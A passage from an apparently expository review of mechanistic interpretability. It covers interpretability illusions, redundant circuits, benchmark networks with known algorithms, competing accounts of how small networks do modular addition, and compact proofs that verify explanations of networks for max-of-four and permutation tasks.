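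Now suppose a researcher swaps only the part of $(u, v)$ that lies along the diagonal, the direction in which $u$ and $v$ increase equally. The pair $(u, v)$ is $(-1, 0)$ without the feature and $(1, 0)$ with it. The difference is $(2, 0)$, and its part along the diagonal is $(1, 1)$. Adding this to the run without the feature gives $(0, 1)$, so $2v + w$ becomes $2 - 1 = 1$ and the answer changes to "yes".

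The network actually uses $w$, although the diagonal appears to be where it stores the feature. The information came from $u$, which the network ignores, and it took effect through $v$, which never varies in normal runs.

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition of an illusion. For instance, a network might really store a feature in a direction that later steps only partly use. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their explanations.

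In November 2026, Sutter, Yao and colleagues reopened the dispute in *Parasite Features* with a more general version of the problem. This version requires one direction that separates two groups of inputs and another that steers the output. Neither direction has to be inactive in normal runs, and each may have its own unrelated function. They proved that if the groups are far enough apart, some invertible linear map connects the two directions and passes the test perfectly. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

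They tested this with a rule that no competent language model should follow, in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". Their map was a rotation followed by a linear change to two of the coordinates, which made it only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone. They used it to find a direction in a Pythia model for which swapping the subject's gender changed the verb from singular to plural.

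The same kind of map appeared to find the carried digit in Llama-3.1-8B. For example, 27 + 64 has a carry from the units and 18 + 11 does not, so inserting the "no carry" value into the first sum should change the answer from 91 to 81. Such interventions often worked, though rotations alone had failed. But the map had combined two perpendicular directions, one that separates sums with a carry from sums without one, and another that raises or lowers the answer by 10. Removing both directions reduced accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needs them for addition. The researchers could also make the "carry" change the answer by amounts other than 10, which a real carry from the units could not do.

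Llama may still compute a carry in another form, such as a nonlinear one. The researchers acknowledge that other components may also have compensated for the removal.

### Redundant parts in language models

Several explanations can also pass the same test because the network has several ways to produce the same output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this *overdetermination*. For example, the backup attention heads described earlier can hide the normal role of a disabled head.

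In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) measured how often this happens in small groups of neurons in three language models with one to two billion parameters. The models answered questions that require an intermediate answer. For example, to answer "Scar" to a question about *The Lion King*, a model first had to identify Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?". In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer above the correct one. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

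Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, at least two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference. Two researchers could therefore have reported circuits for the same behaviour that did not overlap. But each subset's effect was close to a scaled sum of its neurons' individual effects. The subsets may therefore be parts of one large mechanism, each just strong enough to change the preference, rather than rival mechanisms.

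*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also found evidence that explanations are not unique in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that equally defensible choices in the analysis led to circuits that were not functionally interchangeable, so it matters more which one a researcher reports than if they all did the same job.

### Reducing the number of candidates

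The most direct reply is to restrict the alignment map and give a reason for the restriction. Geiger, Harding and Icard, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), report that some neuroscientists consider linear maps too permissive and others consider them too restrictive. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case where a pretrained large language model represented a causal variable nonlinearly, though small recurrent networks do so. Sutter and colleagues' 2025 paper accepts a linear restriction for features that are probably linear, but offers no principled way to decide how complex the map may be for other features. Either way, *Dead Salmons* recommends that researchers report the restriction as an assumption, so that readers don't mistake it for a finding.

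Trying any map on an algorithm that the network can't be following, such as the rule connecting gender to verb number, is a useful check. If that algorithm also passes, the intended algorithm's pass is weak evidence that the network follows it. Testing the map on new inputs is also a strong check, and it revealed which maps depended on familiar names.

Neither check helps much when a network really has redundant parts. *Dead Salmons* recommends more varied interventions in that case, because each new kind can rule out explanations that passed the others. For example, Yavuz found 12 neurons in another small model that seemed important for answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect. The neurons appear to supply a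 nearly constant signal that the model needs, not information about a particular city.

Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation that passes didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They also question why an entirely different explanation should be rejected just because it uses one more neuron.

We could accept several explanations, as long as each predicts the network's behaviour and helps us control it. Physicists do something similar with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the same motion in different terms. Accepting several explanations is reasonable for someone who only wants to steer a model, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether the model follows a particular procedure, because the explanations may disagree about that. In that case, *Dead Salmons* advises researchers to report every explanation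 that fits.

### Networks with a known answer

Running these methods on networks whose algorithm is already known can also show how far to trust them. The tool Tracr converts a short program directly into transformer weights. These weights look unlike those of trained networks, so *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) uses Tracr's programs to train more realistic networks. The training rewards a network for responding to swaps as the program would, and prevents components outside the intended circuit from affecting the output.

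*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) extended this collection and compared several circuit-finding methods on 16 test cases. Each method scores every connection between components, and the three best had a median AUC of at least 0.946 for separating the true circuit's connections from the rest.

A method with a high AUC can still make many errors, because true circuits are small. Suppose a network has 262 connections, and 15 belong to the circuit. With an AUC of 0.95, a typical true connection still ranks below about 12 of the 247 false ones. When Tan and colleagues limited their method to as many connections as the true circuit has, a median of 53% of the connections it chose were correct, and it found a median of 46% of the true circuit. Two older methods did better on both measures, despite having slightly lower AUCs.

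One version of the Subnetwork Probing method found circuits that reproduced the behaviour better than those from Tan and colleagues' method, but it was worse at identifying the true connections.

Results on ordinary networks could well be worse. The largest test network has only 1,520 connections, and the training procedure removes the influence of components outside the circuit, which probably eliminates much of the redundancy that makes language models hard to explain. The procedure also often fails. When Tan and colleagues tried it on 30 more programs, only eight of the resulting networks passed their checks.

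For ordinary transformers, Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit to compare against. If such a network passes an intervention test, researchers can conclude that it is consistent with the intended solution on the swaps they tried. To favour that solution over a rival, they need swaps where the two would give different results. Feucht and colleagues made such swaps between month questions and ordinary sums. The results are good evidence that Llama doesn't count around a circle, but they don't distinguish between the many possible ways of adding the two numbers.

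## Comparing a fully analysed network with the textbook method: modular addition

Comparing a network with its intended solution is easiest when the task is small and everyone agrees on the textbook method. The best-studied task of this kind is *modular addition*, which takes two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to $n-1$ and returns the remainder when their sum is divided by $n$. With $n = 12$, this is how hours add on a clock face with 0 at the top. To add 8 and 6, the textbook method finds the total, 14, divides it by 12 and keeps the remainder, 2.

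A network for this task usually receives each number as an arbitrary label, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. During training it learns an embedding for each number, which is a list of values. There are only $n^2$ possible pairs, so researchers can check the output for every one. They agree that the trained networks give the right answers but disagree about how the networks compute them.

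### Numbers on a circle

Small networks trained on modular addition tend to arrange the numbers around circles. A circle with frequency $f$ puts the number $a$ at the point

$$\big(\cos(2\pi fa/n),\ \sin(2\pi fa/n)\big)$$

With $n = 12$ and $f = 1$, each step from one number to the next is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Adding the angles gives 420°, which is the same position as 60°, the angle for 2.

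A network has the coordinates of the points, not their angles, but two school identities are enough to add the angles:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$$
$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y$$

The number 8 has coordinates (−0.5, −0.87) and 6 has coordinates (−1, 0). The identities give (0.5, 0.87), which is the position of 2. The calculation never produces the total, 14, because 14 and 2 are the same point on this circle.

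To choose an answer, the network gives every candidate $c$ a score. On one circle the score is $\cos(2\pi f(a+b-c)/n)$, which equals 1 for the right answer and less for the others. But the closest wrong answers score 0.87 when $n = 12$, and more than 0.998 when $n = 113$. Adding the scores from a second circle, on which the numbers come in a different order, separates them better:

| Steps between $c$ and the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
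|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with $f = 1$ | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Score with $f = 5$ | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

With one circle the right answer wins by 0.13, and with both it wins by 1.

### The trigonometric algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed that a small transformer adds in this way. They trained it with $n = 113$ on 30% of the 12,769 pairs. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the other pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

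The network used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues looked for the sum of the angles along the ten directions in neuron activations (two per circle) that the network's output weights use. The cosine or sine of the summed angle explained 93% to 98% of the variation along each direction. This is better evidence than a trained probe would give, because the network itself uses these directions to compute its scores. The formula for the scores explained 95% of the variation in the network's actual scores.

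They also tested how removing parts of the network's computation changed its loss, a measure of its error. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much higher, while removing everything except those frequencies lowered it by 70%. Keeping only the ten directions in the neurons' output halved the loss, and removing those directions raised it to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

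The researchers also used the explanation to track a change during training that accuracy did not show. They measured how well earlier versions of the network could do with only the five frequencies, and found that the circles' contribution grew gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, when accuracy on new pairs was still poor. Grokking came afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers.

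These experiments support the beginning and end of the proposed algorithm better than the middle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues did not explain how the layer of neurons produces the cosines and sines of the sum. A review from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still describes the learned algorithm in terms of trigonometric identities, but most of the later disagreement is about this unexplained step.

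### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that networks can fill in the middle step in more than one way. They called the method above the *Clock* and described an alternative, the *Pizza*, that needs no multiplication. The Pizza method takes the midpoint of the two numbers' positions:

$$\tfrac12(E_a + E_b) = \cos\!\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\,\Big(\cos\!\big(w(a+b)/2\big),\ \sin\!\big(w(a+b)/2\big)\Big)$$

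Here $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the two positions and $w = 2\pi f/n$. On the clock face, 8 + 6 and 1 + 1 both give 2. The midpoint of 8 and 6 is at 210°, and the midpoint of 1 and 1 is at 30°, directly across the centre. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, like the line down the middle of two opposite pizza slices.

The network then has to work out which line the midpoint is on. Doubling the angle does this, since 210° and 30° both become 60°. A network can double an angle roughly by using $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$. The neurons in these networks output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged, so they can easily compute absolute values as $|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$.

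The two methods give slightly different scores:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\!\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$
$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \big|\cos\!\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\big|\,\cos\!\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor in the Pizza score is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other, because the midpoint of every such pair is the centre itself. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums are 8 and 10. A Pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that numbers opposite each other on one are closer together on another.

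Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers with $n = 59$. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply information from the two inputs. The other had constant attention, which gives every position the same weight whatever the input. They proposed two measures to tell the methods apart. *Gradient symmetricity* compares how a score responds to small changes in each embedding:

$$s = \text{average over } (a,b,c) \text{ of } \operatorname{sim}\!\left(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a},\ \frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\right)$$

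The function sim is 1 when the two responses point in the same direction, as they should if the network only uses the midpoint. *Distance irrelevance* measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference $d = a - b$, compared with all pairs:

$$q = \frac{\text{average over } d \text{ of the standard deviation among pairs with } a-b=d}{\text{standard deviation among all pairs}}$$

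Distance irrelevance is near 0 if the score depends mostly on the difference between the two inputs, as in the Pizza algorithm. The constant-attention network had a symmetricity of 99% and a distance irrelevance of 0.17, compared with 33% and 0.85 for the ordinary network. The symmetricity result is less impressive than it looks, since constant attention more or less adds the two embeddings by design.

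Zhong and colleagues got better evidence by intervening on the networks. When they kept only one circle in the embeddings, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero for particular differences between $a$ and $b$, as the Pizza formula predicts. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

With one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, and the Clock formula explained 75%. That 75% is high for a wrong formula, but the Clock formula would explain $8/\pi^2$, or 81%, of the variation even in a network that followed the Pizza formula exactly. The 95% that Nanda and colleagues reported is higher than a pure Pizza network would give, so the final scores of the two kinds of network do seem to differ.

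Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention continuously and found a fairly sharp change from Pizza-like to Clock-like measurements. But they analysed only networks whose embeddings formed nearly perfect circles. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task met this standard, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

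### The Chinese Remainder account

In May 2025, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proposed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all these networks follow a single, more general method. They based it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us replace one large remainder problem with several small ones.

For example, 12 is 3 times 4, so we can add 8 and 6 modulo 12 using their remainders after division by 3 and by 4. The remainders after division by 3 are 2 and 0, which add to 2, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. The remainders after division by 4 are 0 and 2, which also add to 2, so the answer must be 2, 6 or 10. Only 2 is in both sets, so the answer is 2. Mathematicians call such sets *cosets*.

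Placing numbers around a circle can sort them into cosets. With $n = 12$ and $f = 4$, each step is 120°, so 2, 5, 8 and 11 are at the same point. When $n$ is prime, different numbers are always at different points, but some are still close together on each circle. McCracken and colleagues call a set of nearby numbers an *approximate coset*. In their account, each neuron responds to an approximate coset that contains the right answer, and neurons with different frequencies respond to different approximate cosets. When the network adds up their contributions, the right answer gets the highest score.

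They found that most neurons in the first layer compute the same simple sum before applying their threshold at zero:

$$\cos(2\pi fa/n + \phi_a) + \cos(2\pi fb/n + \phi_b)$$

The phases $\phi_a$ and $\phi_b$ determine which values of $a$ and $b$ the neuron responds to most. This description contains no products, whereas Nanda and colleagues described neurons using products of sines and cosines. Both descriptions can be right, because they fitted the neurons' outputs after the threshold, which can itself create product terms.

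To test the description, McCracken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with fitted curves in networks of one to four layers. Accuracy stayed at 100% across a wide range of training settings. Replacing the activations checks the intermediate steps more thoroughly than a formula for the final scores does. In the later layers of transformers, however, the simple sums were not enough, so they had to add terms that depend directly on $a+b$.

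They also explained why a network needs only a few circles. If it adds up scores from $m$ circles with random frequencies, the right answer beats every other by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, whenever

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For $n = 113$, six circles give at least a 90% chance that the right answer outscores every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score. For $n = 1{,}000{,}000$, thirteen are enough. As predicted, the number of circles in trained networks grew roughly with the logarithm of $n$. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings were an unexplained exception and learned every available frequency.

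The link to the Chinese Remainder Theorem is looser. When $n$ was 66, networks tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets, as the account predicts. But they often learned only one such frequency alongside others that gave approximate cosets, and the researchers found no meaningful difference between the two kinds of neuron. The definition of an approximate coset also sets no useful limit on how large the neighbourhood can be. The account is general enough to include both the Clock and the Pizza, so we can't use it to determine which one a network uses.

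### One geometry for both

Several of the same researchers returned to that question in December 2025. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, argues that the Clock and Pizza networks use the same method and that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

Their argument starts from the simple sum above. If a neuron has the same phase $\phi$ for both inputs, and $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the two numbers' angles, the sum becomes

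$$(\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b)\cos\phi - (\sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b)\sin\phi$$

The two brackets are the coordinates of the Pizza midpoint, multiplied by 2. The inputs to neurons that share a frequency can therefore contain only the midpoint, no matter how many neurons there are, and together they trace out a flat disc. If the two phases are independent, the inputs contain all four coordinates of the two positions, which trace out a torus (the surface of a doughnut). Neither shape is the single circle that the Clock would produce.

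The researchers checked this on hundreds of trained networks with $n = 59$. Networks that used ordinary attention, used constant attention, or added the two embeddings together mostly formed discs in the first layer. Networks that received the two embeddings side by side formed a torus. Later layers and final scores tended towards a circle in every design. They confirmed these shapes by counting holes, since a disc has none, a circle has one, and a torus has two independent loops.

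They also downloaded the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues released. In the group of neurons they examined, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed the Pizza's disc. The neurons responded most strongly when $a$ and $b$ were close together, which was supposed to be a sign of the Pizza.

This is strong evidence that the first layer of an ordinary-attention network doesn't work as the Clock account says. The theorem adds less evidence because it assumes the simple sums, which already rules out the Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that a few neurons in these networks also have a Clock-like term, apparently because attention does a little of the multiplication.

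The claim that both kinds of network use the same method is harder to accept in full. Neither of the older measures always separates them, but their distributions of gradient symmetricity differ considerably. The two attention designs were 0.775 apart on a statistical measure of distance, which the researchers label a very strong difference in their table but describe as small in their text. The networks seem to share their first-layer geometry but differ in how much later steps depend on the distance between $a$ and $b$.

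### Theory and experiments from 2026

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mostly supports the description of the neurons but doesn't settle whether the Clock ever occurs. The networks in the study had 512 neurons, with $n = 23$, and added the two embeddings before any other step, so they could not have shown a Clock even if other networks use one.

They do explain how neurons with imperfect individual answers produce a correct one together. For an idealised network with squaring neurons, all frequencies and evenly spread phases, they proved that the score of candidate $j$ is proportional to

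$$-1 + \frac{n}{2}\,[j = a+b] + \frac{n}{4}\,[j = 2a] + \frac{n}{4}\,[j = 2b]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, with all sums taken as remainders. For 3 + 8, the right answer, 11, scores 10.5. The candidates 6 and 16, which are twice 3 and twice 8, score 4.75, and the rest score −1. The Pizza's extra factor causes these two false peaks, so the weakness remains but is too small to change the answer.

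He et al. also replaced the threshold at zero in a trained network's neurons with other functions. Accuracy remained 100% with a square or an absolute value, but fell to about 4%, no better than guessing, with a straight line or a cube. Their analysis explains this result, because when the phases are evenly spread, only the part of a neuron's response that is the same for $x$ and $-x$ contributes to the answer.

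In a related result, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that the probability that a network with the usual threshold and independent phases for the two inputs gives the right answer tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) found these independent phases in trained networks with 1,024 neurons and $n = 15$, which agrees with the torus case. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a neuron from a model trained on a more complicated arithmetic task almost exactly matched the predicted wave pattern.

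*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a single trained neuron doesn't always end up with one frequency, so the pattern in large networks isn't a general consequence of training on this task. In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) report a network with $n = 97$ that used essentially one circle. McCracken and colleagues had described such solutions as possible but rare, because the correct answer scores only slightly higher than the next best.

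### Which textbook method?

None of these analyses found a network that computes the total and then takes a remainder. Whether the networks follow the intended solution depends on how its makers stated it:

| Intended solution | Do these networks follow it? |
|---|---|
| The right remainder for every pair, for one chosen $n$ | Yes, if a test of all $n^2$ pairs finds no errors |
| A method that respects the cyclic structure of the numbers | Yes |
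| Find the total, then divide by $n$ and keep the remainder | No |
| One procedure that works for any $n$ | No, each network learns a single $n$ |

The second row is why mathematicians can make sense of the networks' steps. Under modular addition, the numbers from 0 to $n-1$ form a *cyclic group*. Representing its members as rotations is a standard technique, and adding two numbers corresponds to combining their rotations. This meets the earlier condition for agreement, because we get the same answer whether we combine two rotations and translate the result into a number, or translate each rotation first and then do modular addition.

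The condition fails if the domain step is ordinary addition, because no translation can recover 14 from a point that also represents 2. The Pizza's disc doesn't keep the total either. The midpoint of 8 and 6 is at 210°, but the midpoint of 11 and 3, which also total 14, is at 30°.

Researchers who chose the level of description after analysing the network could always find one at which it agrees with the intended solution. The level of description also affects whether two networks count as using the same algorithm. Zhong and colleagues treat the Clock and the Pizza as different algorithms because they combine the inputs differently, while McCracken and colleagues treat them as versions of one algorithm because both combine evidence from several circles.

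Llama-3.1-8B, the language model that adds months, has the opposite entry in the third row because it finds the total before converting it to a month. But Feucht and colleagues found that it also uses circles to compute this total. A group of 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in its layer, does much of the computation for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, which suits decimal numbers rather than a cycle of twelve.

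To test whether the model uses these circles, Feucht and colleagues changed the positions on them while the model answered questions about dates and times. For "four months after March", moving the positions from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. Such changes generally shifted the answers as predicted, but only when the researchers made the inserted signal ten times stronger than normal, so other parts of the model may also represent the total. Llama's method therefore differs from the school method of adding digits and carrying.

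## Turning an explanation into a proof about the model

Competing explanations of the same network are hard to compare when each team measures success differently. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a common measure. An explanation that captures how a network works should help us prove that the network is accurate with less work than running it on every input.

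Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy without requiring an explanation of how the network works. At the other extreme, guaranteeing that the accuracy is at least 0% requires no computation. A *compact proof* falls between the two, guaranteeing that the accuracy is at least some number $b$ with less computation than testing every input. Gross and colleagues judge a proof by how close $b$ is to the true accuracy and how many arithmetic operations the proof requires.

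### The largest of four numbers

They tried this on 151 small transformers trained to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 17 million possible inputs, few enough to test them all, and the transformers got 99.92% right on average.

Each network has one attention head, which pays more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. For the input 30, 29, 29, 29, the 30 receives about 53% of the attention and each 29 about 16%, so the 30 receives more than the three 29s combined.

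The first shortcut in the proofs comes from the network's design. If a one-layer network of this kind is right on certain simple inputs, it must also be right on mixtures of them. For example, it must be right on 5, 2, 9, 7 if it is right on 5, 5, 9, 7, on 2, 2, 9, 7, and on the other inputs of this simple type that we can build from the same numbers. So the proof only has to cover inputs with at most three different numbers.

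Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. For example, small numbers receive little attention, so a proof can treat them as a group and assume the worst case for what the network copies from them.

| Proof | Operations (rounded) | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Test inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers as a group | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
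| Also reduce attention to one rule about size, with a cheap limit on the error | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computing than the first, and its guarantee is only a few percentage points lower. The later proofs have much weaker guarantees, because the simplified account of attention is slightly wrong and the proofs have to assume that every small error does as much damage as possible. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be better for networks whose attention came closer to the simple rule, which is what we would want from a measure of faithfulness.

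Small errors are also the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks. The attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights. When Gross and colleagues simplified each table separately, the worst possible combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee too weak to be useful. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up. An alternative is to reason about typical errors instead of the worst ones, but the result would no longer be a guarantee.

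### Why a false explanation must not fool the verifier

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, used compact proofs to examine a real disagreement. Their proofs come from a *verifier*, a program $V$ that receives a network's weights $\theta$, the task $G$ and a written explanation $\pi$, and returns a guaranteed accuracy. It must satisfy

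$$V(\theta, G, \pi) \le \text{true accuracy of the network}$$

for every possible $\pi$, including false ones. A verifier that took explanations on trust would give 100% to any network whose explanation claimed that it was always right.

The explanation therefore works as a hint. If someone tells us that 8,051 is divisible by 83, we can confirm it with one division instead of searching for a factor. If they wrongly say 89, the division leaves a remainder, so the hint doesn't mislead us. Similarly, a bad explanation can make the verifier's guarantee too low to be useful, but never too high.

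### Two accounts of networks that combine permutations

A permutation is a way of rearranging objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, which form the group $S_5$. The networks receive arbitrary labels for two permutations, $x$ and $y$, and must output the permutation that has the same effect as doing $y$ and then $x$. There are 14,400 possible pairs. Modular addition is a simpler task of the same family, in which the order doesn't matter.

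Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks turn permutations into matrices and multiply them. We can write a permutation of five objects as a five-by-five matrix of zeros with a single 1 in each row and column. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. To score a candidate answer, the network applies the combined permutation, then the reverse of the candidate, and adds up the diagonal of the resulting matrix. This sum is the number of objects that are back where they started, which is five for the right answer and at most three for any other. The networks mostly use a four-dimensional version of these matrices, which lowers every diagonal sum by one.

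Scores of this kind, from just two types of matrix, explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores of the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely. Keeping only this part of the scores reduced the network's error on test data by 70%. But the researchers did not explain how the neurons multiply the matrices.

In 2024, Stander and colleagues studied the same task and described a different algorithm, based on cosets. In their account, each neuron corresponds to a set of permutations, such as the 24 that take the object in place 1 to place 4. If the combined permutation belongs to the set, the contributions of $x$ and $y$ cancel out and the neuron stays inactive. Otherwise the neuron can become active, which shifts the output towards candidates outside the set. Wu and colleagues point out that this account is incomplete. Many choices of weights would produce the cancellation,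 but with some of them the neurons would hardly respond to permutations outside the set, so the network would often be wrong.

### The structure that both accounts missed

Wu and colleagues found that the four-dimensional matrices permute five evenly spaced points. We can think of these points as the five places. The network gives each place a number, which we'll call its *height*.

There is one neuron, or a small group of neurons, for each combination of a starting place $s$ and a finishing place $t$. It compares two places in the middle of the journey: the place $q$ to which $y$ moves the object from $s$, and the place $p$ from which $x$ moves an object to $t$. Its activation is

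$$\max\big(0,\ \text{height}(p) - \text{height}(q)\big)$$

and it lowers the score of every candidate that takes $s$ to $t$.

Suppose that the heights are 1 to 5, that $y$ moves the object in place 1 to place 2, and that $x$ moves objects from place 2 to place 4 and from place 3 to place 5. The right answer moves the object in place 1 to place 4. The neuron for that move compares place 2 with itself, so its activation is 0. The neuron for the move from place 1 to place 5 compares place 3 with place 2, so its activation is 1, and it counts against every candidate that makes that move.

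Only wrong candidates lose points in this way, and all of them do if the heights are all different. Across a wrong candidate's five journeys, each place appears once as $p$ and once as $q$, so the differences in height add up to zero. They can't all be zero, so at least one is positive.

This structure accounts for both sets of earlier observations, since the neurons use the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues found and are inactive in the cases that Stander and colleagues described. It also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional type of matrix much more often than another. The more common type moves five points and needs at least 25 neurons, while the other moves at least ten points and needs 100.

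### From the explanation to a guarantee

In this structure, a candidate's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer. The right answer therefore leads its closest rival by the same amount for all 14,400 pairs, and the verifier can find this lead by running an idealised network on a single pair. It works in four steps:

1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised network that follows the structure exactly, after checking that the points and heights in the explanation fit together as claimed.
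2. It calculates the right answer's lead, or *margin*, in the idealised network.
3. For each pair, it calculates a limit on how far the differences between the real and idealised networks could reduce that margin.
4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than the limit.

If $f$ is a score in the real network and $\tilde f$ the same score in the idealised one, the third step sets an upper limit on

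$$\max_{z \ne xy} \big|\tilde f(z) - f(z)\big| + \tilde f(xy) - f(xy)$$

where $xy$ is the right answer and $z$ is any other candidate. For example, suppose the margin is 5, no wrong candidate's score differs by more than 2, and the right answer's score is at most 1 lower in the real network. The right answer must then still lead by at least 2. If its score could be 4 lower, the verifier would not count the pair, even though the network might well get it right.

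Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for testing every pair. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. The average guarantee was only 50.4%, because most networks had a guarantee of nearly 100% or none at all.

The verifier saves time, but the saving is not yet useful because it leaves out the time needed to find the explanation. The researchers ran an automated search several times for each network and kept the version with the best guarantee. The advantage should grow with the size of the task, since the verifier's computation increases with the square of the number of permutations and the full test's with the cube.

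They also built a verifier for the coset account, and it guaranteed 0% for every network. The result was the same when they trained networks without a usual component that the coset account does not mention. They did not build a separate verifier for the account of Chughtai and colleagues, so the evidence against that account is weaker. They object that it treats the neurons' central calculation as a black box, which leaves little for a verifier to use.

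### What a failed guarantee means

An explanation can be true even if the guarantee derived from it is 0%. Every network that Wu and colleagues examined had the coset pattern that Stander and colleagues reported. A guarantee can fail because the explanation is wrong, because it is true but too incomplete, or because the verifier's assumptions are needlessly pessimistic. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their coset verifier may have made such assumptions.

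When they inspected the networks, they found that 45% did not fit their explanation. The other 55% did fit, though some of them had a guarantee below 95%. In some of the networks that did not fit, the heights varied from neuron to neuron, so the comparisons no longer cancelled out for the right answer. In others, neurons for some of the journeys were missing. The average guarantee was 91.7% for the networks that fitted, which means that the rest had almost no guarantee. The networks that did not fit were still accurate, but nobody could say exactly how they worked.

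The intervention experiments had been a less demanding test. Stander and colleagues had changed their networks in several ways, such as swapping the weights for the two inputs or reversing the sign of one of them, and the results agreed with the coset account. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments on networks that add modulo 53. These networks can't be using the coset algorithm, because 53 is prime and the task therefore has no useful cosets. Each change still affected accuracy or error in the same direction as before. The original results were therefore weak evidence for the coset account, although different results could have counted against it.

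The explanation also worked less well on some other tasks. For $A_5$, a group of 60 permutations, it did not fit 78% of the networks. Even for $S_5$, the researchers could not obtain a meaningful limit on the networks' loss, which depends on how confident the networks are as well as whether they are right.

### Accuracy is not method

The verifier proves that a network gives the right answer for at least a certain share of inputs. Testing all 14,400 pairs also proves this, and would work equally well on a stored table of answers. The explanation is supported by how quickly the verifier reached a high guarantee, which was possible only because the network's weights were close to those of the idealised network. This is good evidence about the steps the network computes, but it isn't part of what the verifier proves.

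A proof can also be fast without relying on an understanding of the algorithm. The second proof for the model that finds the largest of four numbers guaranteed 95.3% accuracy using mostly the network's general design and little of what it had learned.

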